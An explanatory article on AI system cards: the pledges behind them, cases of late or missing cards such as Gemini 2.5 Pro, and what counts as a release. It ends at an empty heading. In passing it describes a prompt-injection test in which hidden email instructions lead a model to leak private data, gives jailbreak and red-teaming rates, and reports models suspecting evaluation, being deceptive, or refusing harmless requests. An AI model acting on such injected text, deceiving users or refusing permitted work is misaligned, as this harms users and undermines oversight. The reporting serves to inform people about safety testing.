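# When AI developers publish system cards, and whether a late one still serves its purpose

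## What a system card is and what developers promised

A system card is a report in which an artificial intelligence developer describes how it tested a model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, all publish system cards, usually on the day the model is released. Some cards have come out weeks later, as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025, and some models have had none. Critics argue that a card published after release comes too late to serve its purpose. Defenders reply that it still gives users and governments information they would otherwise lack. The disagreement is partly about what companies are obliged to do. Before lawmakers set any deadline, companies were expected to publish these reports because of three sets of voluntary pledges made in 2023 and 2024.

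Some developers call the document a model card, which is the older name. Anthropic uses both names. The change log in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a correction from "model card" to "system card" on page 13, then a few lines later refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". Strictly, a "system" includes both the trained model and the filters, monitoring and access rules that the developer puts around it.

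### Inside a 2026 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a typical example. It first covers the model's capabilities. Anthropic reports gains over Claude Opus 5 in coding, computer use, mathematics and long professional tasks. On many tests the new model matches or beats Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that pair describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards.

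Dangerous-capability tests measure whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic compares the results with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for deciding what precautions a model needs. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making weapons that already exist, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as past CB-1 but short of CB-2, because it performed much like Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. On AI research, the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Opus 5.5 equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 in every hacking test that Anthropic reports, though the company sees no sign that it can develop new means of attack.

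Such findings involve a good deal of judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, quotes a biology exercise from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Thirteen of 16 participants working on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions produced with Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would have led to the opposite conclusion.

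The Opus 5.5 card also includes results unfavourable to Anthropic. The company tested the model as an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, without the extra safeguards that customers would have. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse.

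Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological protections as Fable 5.1. It also temporarily set its cyber classifiers, the programs that screen requests for hacking help, to leave a wider margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions. As a result, the classifiers block some harmless work. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

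Outside testers provide a partial check on all this. Anthropic says external tests agreed with its finding on AI research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the testers for the later pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; METR, a research organisation; and Frontier Design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group. Neither developers nor outside testers can be fully confident in their tests, though. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

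The remaining part is the reasoning for release, which connects the test results to the decision to ship. For Opus 5.5, the reasoning is roughly that the model is past CB-1 and has the expanded biological safeguards this requires, but is short of CB-2. Anthropic also believes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, remains low, and it explains why in a separate risk report of August 2026.

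A developer can also release a model that exceeds one of its thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, Astra and Sol. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI rates both "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy. It also rates Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released externally to reach that level. The case for releasing them depends on the safeguards, which OpenAI describes as its strongest yet. To judge that decision, readers need the account of the safeguards as much as the test scores.

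### From two pages to three hundred

System cards grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, though later writers usually date it to 2019). They wanted people to be able to compare models on ethics and fairness as well as on the usual performance measures, and they wanted policymakers to know what to ask about a model. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the intended document as a page or two long. Mitchell and colleagues gave example cards for two programs, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that flags toxic comments.

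*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the nine headings of the model card template, which run from details of the model and its intended use, through evaluation data and metrics, to ethical considerations and caveats. None is specifically about weapons or hacking, which would not be relevant to a model such as a smile detector. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the list of things to test has kept growing. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which skips parts of it. OpenAI published a short *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra alongside the full card on release day.

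Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and that weakness remains. The 2026 cards include more outside testing than the original template called for, but the developer still writes the document and decides what goes in.

### What the companies pledged

The White House commitments came first. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is the one about reports. The companies promised to publish one "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover:

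- the safety evaluations that the company carried out;
- limitations in performance that bear on appropriate use;
- effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, as evidence of its fitness for deployment.

The audience is the public, especially users. The one stated exception is that companies include results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". In practice, the companies decide that themselves. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the pledges left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

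The scope of the commitments is ambiguous, which leaves a loophole. They apply to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and their examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, they cover almost every major model since then. If the frontier moves with the industry, a company doesn't have to publish a report on a new model that is less powerful than a rival's.

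The sixth commitment has no deadline. The preamble comes closer to setting one. It describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and includes publishing the results of risk assessments in that duty. Read strictly, that means publication before release. But the preamble is the administration's introduction, and the companies' own numbered promises do not repeat the timing, so it is weak support for a deadline.

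Three months later, on 30 October 2023, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on a code of their own, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation building the most advanced systems, and it has no list of signatories. The third of its eleven actions calls for transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases". The suggested contents resemble the White House list but add risks to human rights. Under the code, developers should also keep the reports up to date and clear enough for the people who deploy and use the systems to understand.

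Unlike the White House text, the code has no exception for dangerous capabilities, but it contains many qualifiers. Under Action 4, organisations should share information such as evaluation reports with public authorities "as appropriate", and in a way that protects intellectual property. Action 1 addresses timing only for tests, which should take place at several points and "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". The G7 leaders set no date for the public report.

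They did promise to work on ways of monitoring compliance, which led to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* in February 2025. Organisations use it to report how they manage risk. The first round produced 25 reports. CAIDP's list of early filers includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school. These reports cover an organisation's practices as a whole, so they can't replace a report on a particular model.

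The third set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, comes from the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government announced on 21 May 2024 that it and South Korea had secured them from 16 companies: the seven from the White House announcement and nine more, including xAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai. Some press reports wrongly date the commitments to February, possibly because officials updated the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025 to add signatories.

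The Seoul commitments are the vaguest of the three on reports about individual models. AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists public reporting of capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses among the current best practices that companies undertake to follow. It drops the phrase about all new significant releases. Paragraph VII adds a promise of public transparency about how each company assesses and manages risk, but a company may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information where the harm from disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". The White House's reporting commitment has no such commercial exception.

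The Seoul text sets a deadline for safety frameworks, not system cards. The companies agreed to publish a framework by the next AI summit, in France. A framework describes in advance what a company will do if any of its models becomes too dangerous, while a system card reports what the company found in a particular model. The companies also agreed to assess risks before deploying a model but, as in the White House and G7 texts, did not say when the public would see the results. Binding deadlines for publication came only later, with legislation.

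### Four dates, not one

Suppose a developer finishes its tests in January, shows the results to a government in February, opens the model to the public in March and publishes the card in April. All the testing came before release, and officials had a month to object, but users had the model for a month before they could read about its risks. Neither the companies' numbered promises nor the G7's eleven actions require the developer to publish the card sooner.

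Outside testing can begin months before release. In a filing on the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* site, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o and had access to successive versions for several months before deployment. Testers may also receive a different version from the one released. According to Mowshowitz, METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

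Giving a government access to a model is a separate step, and the public may learn nothing from it at the time. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Release can also come in stages. With Gemini 4 Carbon in 2026, Google worked with the US government on testing before release, then gave access to cyber defenders first and left wider availability for later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). In its card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported the work it had done before that deployment and said that testing would continue ahead of a broader one.

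*OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* (Tom's Guide, 2025) quotes a statement in which OpenAI describes its system cards as accounts of safety measurements "at launch", but developers often revise cards after publishing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and the company corrected it two days later. Most of the changes concerned small matters such as a mislabelled figure, a missing credit and American spelling. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its card on 3 September. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to the card, and a week later it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the model.

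## Late, same-day and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before publishing any of its safety findings on the model, which came out in three instalments between April and June 2025. This is the best-documented case of a late card. OpenAI and xAI have also published cards late, in one case by about three months. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to have published mostly on the day of release, based on the few launches with reliable dates for both the model and the card. Such dates are scarce for Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

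### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card

*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) introduced the model on 25 March 2025 as Google's most intelligent and reported that it had gone straight to the top of LMArena, a public ranking of models. Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, called the release "experimental". Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that the announcement did not contain the word "safety" and judged the release among the most irresponsible in recent memory.

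Paying subscribers and developers got the experimental model first, and free users got it four days later, according to 9to5Google. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* confirms that all Gemini users could try it. TIME, which looked into the release in August 2025, puts the number of free users in the hundreds of millions. The lag is 22 days from the first release, or 18 days from 29 March, when free access began.

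On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental. There was still no card on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) published *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google did not answer when they asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, though it had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini.

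### Three documents in twelve weeks

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The document has a cover and seven numbered pages, which matches TIME's count of eight if the cover is included. Kahn and Nolan (2025) counted six in their Fortune article, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. That is too low even without the cover, though the last page holds little more than a list of six safeguards.

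The safety section, which starts on page 5, has five automated scores, all relative to the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a general statement that the new model rarely broke Google's content rules. The main safety limitations Google acknowledged were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when it did. Google also listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but gave no results and named no outside testers. It said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and promised a technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

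Twelve days later, on 28 April, Google replaced the card with a much longer one. TIME describes this version, which came 34 days after the model's release, as a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a further revision dated 9 May, covers a newer version of the model and also includes the results for the March version.

The longer card added the dangerous-capability results. The Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level to get some warning before a model reaches it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the levels, but it passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more.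 Google thought a revision of the model within the next few months might reach that level, and said it was testing more often and speeding up its safeguards. This was probably the most important thing Google had to tell people about the model, and the 16 April card had left it out.

The scores behind the warning were mixed. In capture-the-flag exercises, where the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the March version solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and one of 13 hard ones. On a newer benchmark of attack skills, it solved four of 12 hard challenges, which Google rates at the level of an experienced security professional. In biology, the model gave accurate and detailed answers that could lower some barriers for a poorly resourced attacker, but it could not reliably help one through the most difficult steps. Google mentioned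 "third party external testers" here without naming them, and published only its own results. This leaves a gap in the published chemistry results, because the outside testers covered chemistry and Google's own expert-graded tests did not.

The third instalment, a technical report, came out on 17 June, the same day as the stable version and 84 days after the experimental release in March. *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025), the post that announced the stable version, linked to the report. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) dates the longer report to late June, "months after the full version was released", but the months of delay run from the experimental release, not the stable one.

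The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, includes test results that would matter to an ordinary business customer. Google tested what happens when an attacker hides instructions in an email and the user then asks the model for a summary. The attack succeeds if the model sends the user's private information to the attacker. Google tried three automated ways of writing such instructions, and they worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61.4, 63.8 and 30.8 per cent of 500 test scenarios. That was a clear improvement on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but still a concern for anyone connecting the model to an inbox. Doshi says companies such as Snap and SmartBear had already been using recent versions in their products for some weeks. Neither of the spring cards included these figures, although Google had described its defences in a separate white paper shortly before.

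*Gemini 2.5* also covers privacy and bias, and includes results from automated red teaming, in which other models try to provoke bad behaviour. These models got Gemini 2.5 Pro to break the rules on dangerous content 24.3 per cent of the time, compared with 43.5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The later version of the model solved six of the 12 hard challenges on the benchmark of attack skills, up from four.

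The routine safety scores moved as well. These are the changes relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points, as Google gave them in each document:

| Measure | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May (March version) | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, text | −3.6 | −7.0 | −0.9 |
| Rule violations, several languages | −2.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 |
| Rule violations, image input | −4.2 | −0.8 | +1.8 |
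| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 | +18.4 |
| Following instructions | +12.6 | +4.3 | +14.8 |

In April, Google's results showed Gemini 2.5 Pro breaking the rules on image prompts less often than its predecessor. By June, they showed it breaking them slightly more often. Google had changed the tests in between, and the technical report covers a later version of the model, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable, as Google warns. Google also says that a manual review of the flagged answers found nothing egregious. Still, the April figures for images and for following instructions changed within a month, even for the same version of the model.

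### Had Google finished testing?

Kahn and Nolan report that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said on X that Google seemed not to have finished its safety testing before release, or even by mid-April, which would explain the gaps in the April card. He allowed that Google might instead have had the results and decided to hold them until all its users had the model.

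It is unclear from the record whether Google ran its dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 before release. In a statement to Fortune on 2 April, Google referred to "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release but did not mention the dangerous-capability tests. Assurance evaluations are standard checks by staff outside the development team. In the 16 April card, Google included the dangerous-capability tests in a list of activities "held prior to release". By 9 May, it had removed "prior to release" from that sentence and moved the tests to their own section, where it explains that its evaluations of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

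That explanation reads as though Google relied at least partly on the older model's results when it released the new one. It could also simply describe how the framework schedules tests, and an editor could have cut the missing words just to tidy the text. But if Bankston was right, Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro late, which is worse than publishing the documentation late.

In August 2025 Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March, so UK AISI could not have influenced the decision to release it. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers. The public learned from TIME, about five months after release, which outsiders had tested the model.

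### The parliamentarians' letter

TIME had asked because of an open letter. On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. TIME and Fortune both reported 60 signatories from British parliaments, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne, and PauseAI's page now counts 63. They accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and asked it to do three things:

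- define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- state, for each release, which government agencies and independent parties tested the model, and when.

The letter is a little unfair on the dates. Its signatories complain that a minimal card appeared "a month later", but the gap was 22 days, and they don't mention the longer card of 28 April. PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, gets the dates right and makes two separate charges: that Google broke the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment, and that it explicitly broke paragraph VIII, in which companies undertake to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models.

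The complaint about paragraph VIII is stronger. A card that is three weeks late does not break any deadline in the Seoul text, but Google would not say for months whether a government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though reporters had asked directly. PauseAI adds that none of Google's later reports said whether governments were involved. That is nearly right, but *Gemini 2.5* says that Google's general process includes bringing in "domain experts and a government body" for models with new capabilities, without naming the body.

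A Google spokesperson replied to TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models go through rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The claim about checks is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro only if checks after release count. Google partly met the request for disclosure by naming its testers to TIME. In the statements that TIME and Nolan quote, it does not define deployment or give a timeline.

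### OpenAI, xAI and the reports that never came

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in February 2025. It said it had tested the tool rigorously, but it didn't publish the system card until 22 days later, by TIME's count. The delay was as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's but drew much less attention. OpenAI took far longer with GPT-4o, one of the most popular models in the world. It released the model in May 2024 and published the card in August, after about three months of public use.

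xAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. On 29 August TIME reported that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for it. The card that xAI did publish carries an August date, so either TIME missed it or xAI posted it at the very end of the month or later. The lag was a matter of weeks in any case.

Google had been late before. According to Gülen's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Google published its previous dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model the company had announced that February. The 34-day delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro was shorter.

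Some models never got a report. OpenAI declined to write one for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". A model that stays experimental may therefore never get a card.

A system card published promptly is not necessarily useful. Kahn and Nolan found that Meta's card for the then newly released Llama 4 was about as short and thin on detail as Google's 16 April card, and safety researchers criticised both.

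### Release dates and card dates in 2026

The lag between a model's release and its system card is hard to work out from developers' own pages. Google's list shows only the date it last updated each card. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, 94 days after the model's release, although Google had already published earlier versions of the card. The list therefore gives only an upper limit on the lag, unless the date matches the day of release.

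The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash is dated 2 September 2026, the day Google launched the model according to iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Google last updated that model's card on 13 October, so the card may have been published with the announcement or up to 13 days later.

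Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns developers' cards into trading cards. Its index lists 28 models from nine companies, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. These models therefore have some kind of document. But the index gives a single month for each model, without separate dates for the release and the card, so a card published three weeks late could easily fall in the same month as the release.

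| Model | Developer | Release | First system card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | August 2024 | about three months |
| Deep Research | OpenAI | February 2025 | 22 days later, by TIME's count | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | by 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 day |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | August 2025 or later | several weeks |
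| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 days |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 0 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 30 September 2026 (restricted) | by 13 October 2026 | 0 to 13 days |
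| Muse Glimmer | Meta | August 2026 | day unknown | unknown |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | August 2026 | day unknown | unknown |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | August 2026, by Free Systems' index | day unknown | unknown |

The lags appear to have fallen from three weeks or more to zero. For Google and OpenAI the improvement is probably real, at least on their main models. Both published late cards for important releases in 2024 or 2025, but their cards for the 2026 launches with firm dates were on time.

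But the comparison makes 2026 look better than it should. The late cases from 2024 and 2025 are in the table because people complained about them, while the 2026 launches are there because their dates are easy to find, and companies with clear dates tend to be the ones that publish promptly. Late publication also wasn't the norm in 2025. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report on the same day that Google published its late card, and TIME mentions GPT-5 as another launch with a same-day report. The table has no late cards from Anthropic, so it can't show Anthropic's delays shrinking.

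The sample is also very small. Only four launches in 2026, by three companies, are confirmed to have had a system card on launch day. Even if half of all launches had late cards, four picked at random would all be on time about one time in sixteen, and these four were not picked at random. The most serious gap in the evidence is xAI's 2026 lag, which is unknown, because xAI was late in 2025.

### Did Gemini 3.5 go without a full report?

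A system card published on release day can still leave out the fuller results. In November 2025 Google DeepMind published a separate document on the risks of severe harm from Gemini 3 Pro, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It covers weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory look at misalignment. In July 2026 posts on social media claimed that Google had published nothing comparable for the model's successor, Gemini 3.5.

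The claim is correct but incomplete. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page listed only Gemini 3 Pro under its safety reports. By Google's own description on that page, model cards summarise the full results in those reports, so a card is no substitute for a report. But Google does list model cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash, dated 19 May, and 3.5 Flash-Lite, dated 21 July.

The posts missed that Google had not yet released the natural successor to Gemini 3 Pro. Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May alongside 3.5 Flash and planned to launch it in June, but had still not done so by 20 July, according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026). United Daily News later reported, in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026), that Google had shelved it. The 3.5 models that people could use in July were smaller and cheaper. Google DeepMind's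 *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes that model as based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and suited to high-volume work such as translation, so it would be odd to expect the same report for it as for a flagship.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better example for the critics. It was a Pro model, its card is dated 19 February 2026, and it too was missing from the safety reports on Google's July page. Google had promised in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card of 16 April 2025 to publish further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", but by 9 May the card no longer included that sentence.

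## What counts as a release

Whether a system card is late depends on which date counts as the release, and developers give people access to their models in stages. Employees usually get a model first, followed by outside testers and selected partners. The public gets it next, often in a version labelled "experimental" or "preview", and paying customers may get it before everyone else. General availability, when the developer offers a finished version to all its customers, can come months later. A company accused of publishing late can often point to a later stage and argue that the real release had not happened yet.

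### How the choice of date changes the lag

GPT-5.5 passed through most of these stages in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes tests based on records of internal use of an unfinished version. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two early versions between 2 and 9 April, and nearly 200 partners gave feedback on real uses before release. OpenAI published the card on 23 April. A day later it added details of the safeguards for the API, the service that lets other companies build the model into their own software. The card seems to have been on time if the public launch counts as the release, but it was late if the partners' first use does. OpenAI doesn't give the date of that first use, so outsiders can't work out how late the card was.

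Some people use a model before its release without knowing it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was deceptive 1.6 per cent of the time in "pre-release AB-test traffic". In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares the results with those from the old one, so some ChatGPT users were probably getting answers from GPT-5.2 before OpenAI announced it. GPT-4.1 had a more open trial. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that it had already been on OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, for two weeks under the code name Quasar. If that trial counts as the release, even a system card published on launch day would have been two weeks late.

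For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the choice of date decides whether Google was late at all:

| Date taken as the release | First card, 16 April 2025 | Longer card, 28 April | Technical report, 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental version for subscribers and developers, 25 March | 22 days late | 34 days late | 84 days late |
| Experimental version for free users, 29 March | 18 days late | 30 days late | 80 days late |
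| General availability, 17 June | 62 days early | 50 days early | same day |

A developer can also publish a system card at one of the earlier stages. OpenAI issued one for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, so Mowshowitz was able to review it in *GPT-5.6* while most people were still waiting for the model.

### Google's "experimental" defence

According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi said in April 2025 that Google releases experimental versions of a model in a limited way to collect feedback and improve the model before the production launch. It then publishes a card describing the safety tests it has already done. Gülen reports that Google similarly published its longer technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

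There is some reason to wait for the finished version of a model before publishing its card. A model can change a good deal after a trial, and a card written for the trial might mislead people who use the later version. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety scores changed between April and June. If Google had given the trial version only to a few hundred volunteers, few people would have objected to its waiting to publish a card.

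But days before Doshi gave her explanation, Google had opened the model to all its free users, writing on X that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, Mowshowitz acknowledged the experimental label but called the launch "a rather widespread release". The parliamentarians who wrote to Google that August wanted public access to count as deployment, and argued that the label did not remove Google's safety obligations. One of them, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes don't work.

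In its launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Google called the experimental version "our first 2.5 release", which doesn't help its case either. By late June, Google had documented that version anyway, in a single card that also covered the preview and generally available versions (Google, 2025).

The main weakness of the defence is that, according to Doshi, Google had already run its safety tests. If so, it could have published the results on 25 March with a warning that the model would change, much as it did three weeks later, when the model was still labelled "preview". The parliamentarians have the stronger argument, because someone who connects an unfinished model to their inbox runs at least the same risk as someone who connects the finished one.

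### GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on Monday 14 April 2025, initially for developers using the API. It did not dispute that this was a release, but argued that this kind of release did not need a card. In a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025), OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo says that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". According to Nolan, this was because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI did not release those two models until 16 April, so its customers could not yet use them when GPT-4.1 came out.

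The argument fits the narrower reading of the White House commitments, under which companies owe reports only on models more powerful than the current frontier. It also makes sense for dangerous-capability tests. If a company has tested a stronger model and found that it offers little help with weapons, a weaker one is unlikely to offer more.

It works less well for the rest of a system card, because a less capable model can still behave worse. According to the Wikipedia article *GPT-4.1*, two teams, one led by the Oxford researcher Owain Evans and the other at the start-up SplxAI, independently found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o. The article also quotes Mowshowitz, who criticised OpenAI for doing too little safety testing and said he hated the precedent.

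OpenAI did later document GPT-4.1. On 14 May, 30 days after the API launch, it brought the model to paying ChatGPT users and wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that the model had gone through standard safety evaluations, with detailed results in its new Safety Evaluations Hub. On the same day, OpenAI made the smaller GPT-4.1 mini the fallback for free users who reached their GPT-4o limit. An exemption for models behind the frontier can therefore cover models that a great many people use.

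### The Pro versions

OpenAI sells Pro versions of its main models for difficult work. A Pro version generally runs the same model but uses more computing power on each question, making several attempts in parallel before it gives one answer. OpenAI calls this parallel test-time compute. GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, and neither had its own card. The December card introduces GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is about the Thinking version.

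Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected to this in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" stands for state of the art). While working on a safety evaluation of another model, they mistakenly ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000. Without tools, Pro scored 78.3 per cent on questions about scientific figures, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 scored with tools. They looked for official safety results to compare with their own and found none. They guessed that for about two months, until Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, the world's best model at biology with both peaceful and harmful uses had no published safety tests.

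They made a similar case about GPT-5.4 Pro, using capability scores from the companies' own announcements. The model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on four of five comparisons, though one was nearly a tie. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 83.3 per cent, against 77.1 for Gemini and 68.8 for Opus. They inferred from such scores that GPT-5.4 Pro would probably also lead on tests of virology knowledge, which they had not run. They thought the model was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters would still apply. But they said they would bet significant money that OpenAI had not tested Pro as thoroughly as Thinking.

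These comparisons leave out the one that matters most to a reader of the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, which is how much stronger Pro is than Thinking. A lead over Google's and Anthropic's models doesn't show that.

#### The correction

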